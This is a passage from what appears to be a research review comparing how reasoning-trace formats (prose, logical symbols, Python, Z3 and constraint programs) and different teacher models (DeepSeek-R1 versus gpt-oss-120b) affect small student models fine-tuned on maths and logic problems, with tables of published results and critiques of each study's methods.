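The out-of-distribution tests contain harder versions of these puzzles and, in each group, two kinds that the student hasn't trained on. For the algorithmic group, these are counting letters and counting prime numbers. For the cognitive group, they are finding a detail in a longer text and working out the pattern in a grid.

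| Format | Algorithmic, easy | Algorithmic, out of distribution | Cognitive, easy | Cognitive, out of distribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare answer | 22.5% | 4.5% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| Short prose | 51.6% | 11.4% | 51.9% | 38.0% |
| Free prose | 57.7% | 11.7% | 44.9% | 36.1% |
| Executed program | 96.7% | 63.7% | 51.1% | 35.0% |

Across all the algorithmic tests, the executed program scores 73.2% and free prose 19.9%. These puzzles suit a program unusually well. To convert 5,000 to base 9 in prose, the student has to divide by 9 four times and track the remainders, which give 6765. In code, it can write one short loop that works for any number and base. Harder versions need a longer calculation in prose but almost the same program. Counting letters is also awkward for a model that reads text as tokens, while Python can do it with one command. The experiment had no simulated-program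 format, so it doesn't show how much of this lead comes from the interpreter.

On the cognitive puzzles, the bare answer scores highest, with 49.8% overall, against 42.2% for short prose, 39.7% for executed programs and 38.8% for free prose. Prasad and colleagues connect this to *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which found that traces help little on questions that mainly require knowledge. That explanation fits poorly, because rotating a cube or counting rectangles takes hardly any knowledge. In a number sequence, the hard part is finding the rule, and an interpreter can't help until the student has found it. This might explain why programs lose their advantage, but not why every kind of trace does worse than no trace.

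The answer filter may partly explain this, if it removed many of the harder puzzles from the trace formats. Prasad and colleagues don't report how many puzzles remained in each format.

### Would other students give the same ranking?

Most of the evidence comes from two small student models in one family. The 27-billion-parameter model that wrote nearly all their traces belongs to the same family, which may have made its prose easier for them to learn. All six word-problem tests consist of GSM8K problems or variants of them, so they measure how well a student handles changes to school word problems and give little evidence of how it would do in a new subject.

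On the ordinary test, an earlier comparison with a different model family favoured Python programs over prose, whereas prose was ahead by almost 5 points for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3. In *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving*, Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Galactica, a model pre-trained on scientific text and code, on GSM8K solutions in prose and in several styles of program. They completed by hand the programs that the teacher couldn't write, so the program formats kept the hardest problems. The 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 41.0% with prose and 57.1% with Python programs, and the 30-billion-parameter one scored 57.4% and 68.3%.

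The advantage of programs had already shrunk from 16 points to 11 between the two sizes of Galactica. Gemma-3 is a newer model and probably makes fewer mistakes with the small numbers in ordinary GSM8K problems, so an interpreter has fewer mistakes to correct. If so, the lead on GSM-Hard should also shrink for students that can multiply large numbers reliably.

Jie and colleagues also found that the student learned better from some program formats than others. The smaller student scored 57.1% on GSM8K when fine-tuned on Python programs with descriptive variable names, and 50.2% when fine-tuned on equivalent programs in Wolfram Language, which is designed for mathematics. Replacing the descriptive names with labels such as v1 and v2 made little difference on GSM8K but lowered the score on SVAMP, another set of word problems, from 69.3% to 59.1%. An interpreter did the calculations in every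 case, so these differences come from how well the student learned to write the programs.

Giving a student model tools can help as much as making it larger. In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025), a 0.5-billion-parameter student that learned to search for information and run code matched a 1.5-billion-parameter student that learned from prose traces. A 7-billion-parameter student with the tools beat a 32-billion-parameter one without them. Because the students with tools could look up facts as well as run code, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of programs.

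## Natural language, symbols and code in logic problems

An interpreter helps with word problems mainly by doing the arithmetic, but logic problems contain little arithmetic. The hard part is usually finding a chain of inferences, or a combination of values that satisfies every condition. A student model can write out this search in prose or logical symbols, or it can write a program that does the search.

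### One deduction in four formats

Suppose we know three facts about a house. If the alarm is armed and the door is open, the siren is not silent. The siren is silent. The alarm is armed. The task is to prove that the door is not open.

A prose trace might read: "Suppose the door is open. The alarm is armed, so the siren is not silent. But the siren is silent, which is a contradiction. So the door is not open."

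A symbolic trace uses A for "the alarm is armed", D for "the door is open" and S for "the siren is silent". The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then".

```
Fact 1: (A ∧ D) → ¬S
Fact 2: S
Fact 3: A
Step 1: assume D
Step 2: from fact 3 and step 1, A ∧ D
Step 3: from fact 1 and step 2, ¬S
Step 4: contradiction with fact 2
Step 5: therefore ¬D
```

A Python program can try all eight combinations of true and false, keep those that fit the facts, and check whether the door is open in any of them:

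```python
from itertools import product
doors = [d for a, d, s in product([True, False], repeat=3)
         if (not (a and d) or not s) and s and a]
print("not proved" if any(doors) else "proved")
```

The last version is input for Z3, a solver that determines whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once:

```python
from z3 import *
A, D, S = Bools("A D S")
solver = Solver()
solver.add(Implies(And(A, D), Not(S)), S, A)
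solver.add(D)
print(solver.check())
```

The final condition is that the door is open. Z3 prints "unsat", which means the conditions can't all be true, so the door must be closed.

In prose and symbols, the student writes every inference itself. In Python, it decides how to search and the interpreter runs the search. For Z3, it only translates the facts. Constraint programming is similar, in that the student lists the variables, their possible values and the rules, and a software library looks for a combination that fits.

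### The same proofs in prose and in symbols

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 12,700 logic problems with known proofs. FLD, a generator that builds problems from random statements such as "This wormhole shines chemoimmunology" so that world knowledge doesn't help, produced 9,500 of them. These consisted of 500 problems for each proof length from 0 to 15 steps and 1,500 whose hypothesis could be neither proved nor disproved. The other 3,200 were three-step deductions from the ProntoQA dataset.

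They wrote the training outputs in four styles:

- Prose: every step is an English sentence.
- Structured symbols: the trace defines each letter, translates each fact into a formula and then gives the proof.
- Filtered symbols: the same, but with irrelevant facts removed from both the question and the trace.
- Direct symbols: the trace goes straight to formulas without defining the letters.

The underlying proofs came with the datasets, and GPT-4.1 wrote only a small part of the text. The styles therefore follow nearly the same steps, so the comparison is better controlled than if a teacher model had solved each problem separately in every format.

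The tests included new FLD problems with proofs of up to 19 steps and ProntoQA problems with five steps. Two more tests came from sources that the students had not trained on, FOLIO (203 human-written problems) and Multi-LogiEval (390 of its deeper problems). The table gives Llama's accuracy.

| Training style | FLD | ProntoQA | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.7% | 64.6% | 54.7% | 40.5% |
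| Prose | 67.5% | 99.6% | 57.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured symbols | 63.2% | 99.8% | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| Filtered symbols | 66.7% | 91.0% | 54.7% | 50.8% |
| Direct symbols | 52.8% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 53.9% |

Prose leads most clearly on Multi-LogiEval, where the gap of almost 12 points is too large to be sampling error. On FOLIO, no style improves on the original model by more than chance could explain. Qwen also does best on Multi-LogiEval after training on prose, but by a smaller margin, scoring 64.3% compared with 57.7% to 61.0% for the symbolic styles. Training on direct symbols lowers Qwen's ProntoQA score from 90.6% to 61.4%. In that style the student has to work out what each letter stands for without writing it down, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the resulting ambiguity causes the poor results.

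The ranking changes for Llama on FLD proofs of 16 to 19 steps, which are longer than any in training. Llama scores 62.5% with filtered symbols, 58.5% with structured symbols and 46.0% with prose. Qwen, by contrast, scores 52.5% with prose and no more than 45.0% with any symbolic style.

Llama's result on long proofs is weaker evidence for symbols than it looks. At each length, half the hypotheses are provable and half disprovable, so a student model that always answered "proved" would score 50%. The filtered style changes the question as well as the trace, so its lead may come more from the missing facts than from the symbols.

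The published figures for Llama are also inconsistent. The scores by proof length imply that the prose student solved 633 of the 1,000 provable or disprovable problems. To reach its overall score of 67.5% on all 1,100 FLD problems, it would have needed about 110 correct answers on the remaining 100. For structured symbols, the scores by length imply 713 correct answers on the 1,000 problems, but the overall score implies only 695 on all 1,100. The two sets of scores may come from different runs, or someone may have swapped the prose and structured figures in one of the tables. If the swap was in the scores by length, filtered symbols lead prose on the longest proofs by 4 points instead of 16.5.

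### Are the steps themselves sound?

A student can guess "proved" or "disproved", so Zhou and colleagues also examined the written proofs. A step is valid if it follows from its premises, relevant if a later step uses its conclusion, and atomic if it applies a single rule of inference. In the prose proof about the house, "The alarm is armed, so the siren is not silent" is valid but not atomic, because it combines steps 2 and 3 of the symbolic proof.

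GPT-4.1-mini judged the validity and atomicity of each step, and its judgments matched human labels on more than 98% of 200 steps. The table gives the share of solutions in which every step passed.

| Student and training style | All valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, prose | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama, structured symbols | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama, filtered symbols | 21.8% | 16.9% | 12.4% |
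| Llama, direct symbols | 33.7% | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen, prose | 27.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen, structured symbols | 35.3% | 9.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen, filtered symbols | 16.7% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, direct symbols | 19.7% | 0.3% | 11.9% |

Fine-tuning on structured symbols roughly doubles the share of solutions made entirely of atomic steps and reduces the number of unused steps. The training data don't fully explain this difference. In the paper's printed example, the prose proof has the same eight small steps as the symbolic ones, so models fine-tuned on prose probably learned from ordinary writing in pre-training to merge steps. Prose gives better validity with Llama, but structured symbols do with Qwen.

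As with the mazes, accuracy is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is valid. Of the four Llama students, the one trained on filtered symbols has nearly the highest FLD accuracy but the lowest share of fully valid proofs.

The researchers then looked for signs of reasoning in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each token. They trained simple classifiers on FLD problems with at least ten steps to read three kinds of information from these states.

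One classifier predicted the final answer partway through a proof. For the original Llama, its predictions settled on the right answer an average of 8.0 steps before the end, compared with 8.5 to 9.7 steps after fine-tuning. For Qwen, the figure did not rise. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved the students' ability to write a proof step by step much more than their ability to predict its result.

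Training Llama on prose raised a classifier's score at identifying which statements could be derived next from 32.0% to 51.5%, while training on structured symbols raised it only to 36.1%. No style made much difference for Qwen. Direct symbols gave the best results for telling necessary facts from redundant ones, at 18.5% for both models, compared with 9.9% for the original Llama and 7.4% for the original Qwen. With at most 100 test problems, these gains amount to roughly ten problems each. A classifier can also find information that the model never uses, so these results are weaker evidence about the formats than the written proofs are.

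### Training in one language and testing in another

Each FineLogic student answered in the style it had trained on. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained students in one language and tested them in four: prose, Python, Z3 and constraint programming. GPT-4o wrote the training solutions, and the researchers kept programs that ran and gave the right answer. The problems covered deduction, induction (finding a rule from examples) and abduction (finding a likely explanation).

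This left between 6,300 and 7,500 examples per language. The researchers mixed each set with 15,000 general examples and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on the result. They also trained a control model on the general examples alone. At test time, an external engine ran any programs.

The results table has a row for each training language and a column for each test language, and each cell gives the change in accuracy relative to the control. Training on constraint programs raised accuracy by 28.1 points when the student answered with constraint programs. It also raised accuracy in prose, but lowered it by 15.8 points in Python and 8.9 points in Z3. Training on Python raised accuracy in all three of the other languages.

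A large gain in this table doesn't mean high accuracy, because the control's scores varied widely between languages. The table below shows those scores and the results of another student, which trained on all four languages together.

| Test language | Control: correct | All four: correct | Control: programs that ran | All four: programs that ran |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prose | 49.7% | 52.7% | – | – |
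| Python | 40.0% | 44.0% | 75.4% | 83.5% |
| Z3 | 27.1% | 34.8% | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Constraint programming | 20.0% | 37.0% | 52.2% | 68.1% |

Almost half of the control's constraint programs failed to run, so even a little practice with the library could help a lot. If we count every failed program as wrong, we can calculate accuracy among the programs that ran. This accuracy stays at about 53% for Python, so the whole gain there comes from more programs running, but it rises from 38% to 54% for constraint programming, so there the student also got better at stating the problems.

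Jiang and colleagues suggest that structural differences between the languages explain why constraint programming transfers badly. Another possible cause is that the three program formats look too similar. In this study, Z3 and constraint programs are both Python code that calls a special library. A model fine-tuned on programs that use only one library may call that library when the task requires plain Python or the other library. Counting such calls in the failed programs would test this.

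### Why the two studies seem to disagree

FineLogic and the transfer study measured different things, so the apparent advantage of prose in the first and Python in the second could both hold for the same student. FineLogic compared students answering in their own formats and included no programs. In the transfer study, training on Python improved results in other languages the most, but students still answered most accurately in prose.

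The external engine may matter too, as it did for word problems. Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested logic problems without an interpreter in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025). They had Gemma-2-9B solve training problems in prose, code or truth tables, which list combinations of true and false, as the Python program for the house does. They kept the traces with correct answers, fine-tuned the model on them, and tested each fine-tuned model on FOLIO in all three formats.

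| Trained on | Tested in code | Tested in prose | Tested in truth tables |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| Code | 61.6% | 59.1% | 64.0% |
| Prose | 52.7% | 73.9% | 69.0% |
| Truth tables | 53.2% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| All three | 73.9% | 76.9% | 70.0% |

Without an interpreter, code was the weakest of the three formats, and training on it lowered accuracy in prose by 10 points, or about 21 of the 203 problems. In the transfer study, training on Python had improved accuracy in prose. The missing interpreter can't directly explain this difference, since neither study used one for prose answers. The 15,000 general examples in the transfer study may have preserved the student's prose reasoning, and GPT-4o's tested programs were probably better training material than Gemma's code, which was never run.

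The student trained on all three formats did much better in code than the one trained on code alone, though it also trained on about three times as many examples. The formats may also correct different mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the errors in prose came from overlooking a case in an "either/or" statement or wrongly reversing an "if … then" statement. Of the 13 problems the model solved only with truth tables, 12 involved one or both of these kinds of reasoning.

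Code can also help with logic when the training traces spell out its execution. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on such traces improved results on two logic tests, RuleTaker and Zebra Logic, which had little or no direct training data.

Adding checks run by an interpreter to prose traces can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with and without formal checks between the prose steps. An interpreter ran each check and inserted the result into the trace. Average accuracy on six tests of logic, mathematics and science was 36.3% without the checks and 49.8% with them.

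This comparison changes both the language and the use of an interpreter. It also changes some of the training text, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the formal steps. The model trained on prose was also unusually weak, scoring 56.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, down from 60.2% before fine-tuning. In an early version, every block of reasoning had to end with a formal verdict such as "proved". Models then used Z3 to confirm sums instead of calculating them, and did worse at mathematics until Cao and colleagues relaxed the rule.

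A model can also solve a problem in its trace before writing the program that is supposed to solve it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 outputs from three reasoning models told to leave the solving to a program. In 85% of the traces, the model tried out or ruled out possible values itself, and it usually reached a complete answer. But only 9% of the programs that ran took any part of the answer from the trace.

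The researchers then replaced the values in each problem with placeholders, which the program received only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving from the traces without lowering accuracy, so the programs evidently didn't need the answers in them. But these models were prompted, not fine-tuned for the task, and a small student model might depend more on solving the problem in its trace.

### Familiar languages

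The student's pre-training may also favour some formats. Zhou and colleagues suggest this as a reason prose did well in FineLogic, and Jiang and colleagues suggest the large amount of code in pre-training as a reason Python transfers well. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study measured how much of each language its students had seen.

Experiments with prompted models provide indirect support. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had six models write programs for scheduling problems and logic puzzles. Python beat Z3 in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, although Z3 is designed for such problems and Python programs have to include their own search. In the 2026 study of reasoning traces, most of the programs that produced no output were Z3 programs in which Qwen had called functions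 that don't exist. One would expect this kind of mistake in a language that a model has seen less often.

In *Are you Talking Logic to Me?*, Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) tried to vary familiarity more systematically. They wrote the same logic problems in English and in several formal notations, some of them rare, and fine-tuned two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" without a reasoning trace. On one dataset, the larger model did best with English, scoring an F1 (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.688, against 0.460 for an abstract notation made up mainly of plus and minus signs. The smaller model scored 0.126 with English and 0.350 with the abstract notation. If familiarity alone explained performance, both models should have scored higher with English.

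But that test set had only 61 problems. On a larger dataset, the larger model did best with English, and the smaller one did best with English combined with a formal notation that uses English words. The researchers also estimated how common each notation was in pre-training. They varied the language of the question rather than the trace.

A more direct method is to control the pre-training data. *Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models on formal derivations built from 247 logical patterns before any natural language. These models reached 80% accuracy on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of natural-language text than models that started from random parameters. Fine-tuning both kinds of model on the same proofs, once in prose and once in symbols, would show whether early exposure to logic removes the advantage of prose.

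## Long traces from two different teacher models

Two traces can use the same language but search for the answer differently. One may follow a single line of deduction, while the other keeps trying new ideas. Li, Xi and colleagues studied this difference by training student models on long traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (the May 2025 version of R1) and gpt-oss-120b (an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year).

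### Same problems, different scores

Both teachers correctly solved the same set of about 500,000 maths problems, in traces of up to about 32,000 tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned four pre-trained base models separately on each teacher's traces, with the same settings and nearly the same number of training steps. The table gives each fine-tuned model's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

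| Student | Trained on R1 | Trained on gpt-oss | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% | 5.3 |

For the Qwen students, the gap comes from the harder tests. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, they score between 95% and 99% with either teacher. On BeyondAIME, a much harder set, those taught by gpt-oss score 7 to 8 points higher.

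The gap between the R1 and gpt-oss students remained when the researchers trained two of the students for up to 4,500 steps, until their scores levelled off. This suggests that the R1 students were not behind merely because their longer traces required more training. The R1 students also write longer answers, and the tests cut off every answer at 32,000 tokens. With a limit of 96,000 tokens, the R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9% instead of 49.5%, so the usual limit lowers these students' scores considerably. The gpt-oss students were still ahead at the higher limit.

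### Lower loss, worse students

The students fitted the R1 traces much more closely than the gpt-oss traces. Their training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 per token on R1 data and at about 0.6 on gpt-oss data. Despite their lower loss, the students trained on R1 traces did not outperform those trained on gpt-oss traces.

Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to dilution by easily predicted tokens. After training, about 75% of the tokens in the R1 traces had a loss below 0.1, meaning the student gave each of them a probability above 90%. These are mostly routine tokens, such as those in a simple sum. The high losses fall on words that steer the reasoning, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably" in the R1 traces and "Thus", "indeed" and "yields" in the gpt-oss traces. The average loss on a selection of such words was similar after training, at 1.53 for R1 and 1.78 for gpt-oss.

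The overall loss therefore depends heavily on how many routine tokens surround the steering words. If p is the share of steering words, then

$$\text{average loss} = p \cdot \ell_{\text{steering}} + (1-p) \cdot \ell_{\text{routine}}$$

Suppose that routine tokens have a loss of 0.05 with both teachers. Steering words would then make up about 13% of R1's tokens, given its average loss of 0.25, and about 32% of gpt-oss's, given its average of 0.6. The routine loss is invented, but the example shows how a student can get a much lower average loss without predicting the steering words much better. One weakness of this account is that the researchers picked the steering words from among the tokens with the highest losses, which makes it less surprising that these words have similar average losses with both teachers.

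Earlier training on a teacher's traces can also lower a student's loss on them. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, compared the same two teachers and found that for one student, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, the loss on R1 traces started very low and hardly changed. They attribute this to R1 traces in the model's earlier training. That can't explain the results for Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5, which both came out before R1.

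A low training loss doesn't always go with a worse student, either. In Tian and colleagues' comparison of three teachers, the best student had the lowest loss. Training loss alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a teacher, which matters for any measure based on how well traces fit the student.

### How often each teacher changes direction

To compare the reasoning itself, Li, Xi and colleagues sampled 100 problems and split each teacher's traces into steps of roughly one sentence. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled each step as proposing a new idea, deducing something from what came before, verifying a result, or backtracking from a dead end. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of 200 steps.

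| | R1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steps per trace | 260 | 113 |
| Steps that propose an idea | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Steps that deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 53% | 34% |

This pattern is called branching. R1 often turns to a new idea before it has followed through on the last one. The difference is larger in counts than in percentages, because R1's traces also have more than twice as many steps. An average R1 trace contains about 87 proposals, compared with 25 for gpt-oss. It also contains more deductions, about 161 compared with 84, but R1 still makes more proposals per deduction.

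The labels may partly reflect word choice. The instructions to the labelling model listed "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" as signs of a proposal, so a teacher that uses these words often will seem to branch more even if its reasoning is much the same.

Students trained on R1 pick up its habit of following one proposal with another. On AIME 2024 problems, the Qwen3-8B trained on R1 was 12% more likely to do this than the Qwen3-8B trained on gpt-oss. In one answer, the R1-trained student has to find where a parabola meets a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees. It considers whether the point might be the origin, lie on an axis, or have a coordinate that is the root of a quadratic, and it drops most of these ideas after a sentence. Li, Xi and colleagues argue that R1's students waste their limited space in this way and sometimes return to ideas that have already failed.

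### Deleting steps and removing traces

To test whether branching causes the lower scores it correlates with, the researchers changed the training data and trained the students again. They first deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace, which should lower accuracy a lot if each step depends on the previous ones. Students of gpt-oss lost clearly more accuracy than students of R1, whose scores barely fell and on some tests rose. The same held for Qwen3-8B when they deleted 20% or 30% of the steps.

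This is good evidence that R1's traces contain more steps that a student can do without, but weaker evidence that those steps do harm. Random deletions would also do little damage to a trace that repeats its results, and the repetition might help a student.

The researchers tested for harm by removing whole traces, using two substitutes for labelling every step in 500,000 traces. One compares the number of steps, n, that the two teachers need for the same problem:

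$$\frac{n_{\text{R1}} - n_{\text{gpt-oss}}}{n_{\text{R1}}}$$

A high value suggests that R1 took many detours. Removing the 10% of R1 traces with the highest values raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 1.5 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.6.

The other substitute, which needs only R1's traces, is the share of steps that contain words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively". The table shows the results when the researchers removed traces by this measure, along with two controls: keeping the traces that branch most, and removing the longest ones. The last column gives the results with the higher limit on answer length.

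| Training data | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All R1 traces | 57.4% | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| Without the 20% that branch most | 59.4% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
| Without the 20% that branch least | 56.4% | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Only the half that branches least | 59.6% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Only the half that branches most | 56.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| Without the longest 20% | 54.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

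In every case, removing the traces that branch most helped, and removing those that branch least hurt. The two halves of the data are the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the 3.4-point difference between them for Qwen3-8B.

They could come from the problems, though. The comparison between teachers kept the problems fixed, but the two halves of the R1 data contain different problems. R1 may write "Perhaps" most often on problems that make poor training material for some other reason, such as those where it guesses the answer from the form it expects. The control for length has a similar difficulty. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, and other experiments have found that hard problems are especially valuable in training. The large losses in that control show that the benefit of filtering doesn't come from removing long traces, but not that a student needs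 long solutions. Choosing among several R1 traces for each problem by how much they branch would avoid both difficulties.

Even if we take the results at face value, branching explains only part of the gap between the teachers. The best filter raised Qwen3-8B by 2.2 points, while switching to gpt-oss raised it by 5.3. For Qwen2.5-7B at the usual limit, the best filter (removing only the 10% of traces that branch most) recovered 1.8 points of the 5.1-point gap. Branching could explain more of the gap than these figures suggest, since the remaining traces may still branch more than those of gpt-oss. The researchers don't report filtering results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had by far the largest gap.

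### The same teachers in other experiments

Three other groups have compared R1 and gpt-oss-120b on shared maths problems, with different results.

Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, also found a large lead for gpt-oss. They took 50,000 problems and 264,000 traces from each teacher, and set gpt-oss to its highest effort so that the traces had comparable lengths. Their student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 77.1% on AIME 2025 after training on gpt-oss traces and 59.4% after training on R1 traces. Training on an equal mix of the two gave 66.3%, close to the midpoint, so the two styles did not complement each other.

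Shmidman and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between training on traces from gpt-oss and training on traces from R1. They trained two models with 12 billion parameters on 242,000 problems that both teachers had solved. The gpt-oss traces, generated at its default effort, averaged 3,500 tokens, compared with 15,500 for R1. Nemotron-Nano solved 83.3% of AIME 2025 with either teacher, and the scores on two easier tests differed by at most one point. Models trained on gpt-oss traces wrote about a quarter as many tokens on average as those trained on R1 traces.

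The pass@8 measure probably hides some of the difference between the teachers. It normally counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right, so a student that succeeds once scores as well as one that always succeeds. The amount of repetition also differed, because each run covered about 11.5 billion tokens, enough for roughly 3 passes through the R1 traces and 14 through the shorter gpt-oss traces.

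Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, found the opposite of Li, Xi and colleagues. They had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 problems and trained five students on each teacher's traces. All five scored about 7 to 13 points higher with R1's traces than with those from gpt-oss-120b at high effort. Llama-3.1-8B was a student in both studies, and the teacher that worked better for it was different in each.

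| Study | Problems | Student and test | R1 | gpt-oss |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Li, Xi and colleagues | 500,000 | Llama-3.1-8B, five tests | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Shmidman and colleagues | 242,000 | Mistral-Nemo 12B, AIME 2025, pass@8 | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Du and colleagues | 50,000 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 77.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | Llama-3.1-8B, four tests | 28.1% | 15.2% |

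The amount of data is a likely reason for the reversal. Yang and colleagues suggest that reasoning from a distant model family, such as gpt-oss, is harder for students to learn. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had an average loss of 1.36 per token on traces from the smaller gpt-oss-20b and 0.83 on traces from R1. A student might benefit from an unfamiliar style only after learning it, which could take far more than 5,000 examples. Nobody has tested this by training on small and large samples of the same traces.

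It may also matter that Yang and colleagues made eight to ten passes through their data and apparently kept traces with wrong answers. Whatever the cause, the reversal means that gpt-oss is not always the better teacher. An explanation based only on branching would also have to account for the lack of comparable harm in the smaller experiment.

### What else differs between teachers

Length, the most obvious difference between traces, explains little by itself. Du and colleagues found a large gap in student performance between traces of comparable length. In Tian and colleagues' data, R1's traces averaged 3,785 tokens and AM-Thinking-v1's averaged 3,757, yet the student trained on R1's traces scored 70.9% on AIME 2024 and the one trained on AM-Thinking-v1's scored 84.3%. The better student wrote longer answers on that test, averaging 15,300 tokens compared with 11,900. On the easier MATH500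 problems, the two students' answers were about equally long.

The teacher's own ability is no better an explanation. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned as well from the traces of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters as from those of R1, which has 671 billion. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports a similar result outside maths, for models that carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Each teacher supplied 8,100 successful attempts at the same set of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest at solving the tasks itself but produced the strongest students, even when the training data excluded every attempt that contained an error message. Some changes of teacher make little difference. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with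 V4-Flash raised a student's average score from 80.6% to 81.0%.

The wording of the trace can have a large effect even when the answer stays the same. *TraceForge* kept the final answers of one teacher, GPT-6.1-SOL, and changed only the model that wrote the reasoning leading to them. On two coding tests, students scored 59% and 60% with traces in the style of their own model family, and 4% and 7% with traces from another generator. Scores that low suggest the second group had largely stopped producing working code, so this is an extreme case. In a more ordinary comparison, students trained on traces rewritten in the family's style scored 4 and 7 points higher than students trained on a teacher's own traces.

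R1's traces differ from gpt-oss's in both wording and branching, and filtering by words such as "Perhaps" changes both. Rewriting R1's traces in gpt-oss's vocabulary while keeping every idea would help separate the effect of wording from that of branching.

### Do these tests measure generalisation?

Li, Xi and colleagues describe their result as a difference in generalisation, meaning accuracy on problems that were not in the training data. This is a broader sense of the word than in the experiments with longer sums or unfamiliar mazes. Their training problems came partly from NuminaMath, which includes problems from the MATH dataset, AIME and olympiads, so MATH500 is close to an in-distribution test. The other four tests contain new and mostly harder problems of a familiar kind, but nobody has specified how they differ from the training problems.

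The results show that gpt-oss traces can teach a student to solve harder competition problems, but not whether the student would also do better in science or programming, which the researchers name as a limitation. Tian and colleagues included a programming test, on which the student of AM-Thinking-v1 scored 65.9% and the student of R1 57.0%. But about a sixth of their training examples were programming problems, so that test also measures a skill the students had practised.

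### Shorter traces for smaller students

All the students in Li, Xi and colleagues' study had at least 7 billion parameters. Smaller students may not benefit from long traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) had two 32-billion-parameter teachers solve the 7,500 training problems in MATH. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces with reflection, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five maths tests.

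| Student size | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Four Llama students followed the same pattern. The models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, while those with 8 and 70 billion did better with long ones. Differences in knowledge may explain part of the effect of size, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths lost much less from long traces than a general model of the same size.

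The crossover also depends on the amount of data. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long traces from R1. With 8,000 traces, even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 50% to 45%. It passed its original score with 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed its own with 32,000. The smallest models never recovered. With all 220,000 traces, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 11%, down from 14% before fine-tuning, and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 scored 15%, down from 24%.

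Luo and colleagues think that small student models copy the style of long reasoning before they can do the reasoning. Training on only 8,000 examples raised the share of Qwen answers with some form of reflection from under 5% to about 75%. In the models they examined, reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer, and the extra steps create more chances for error.

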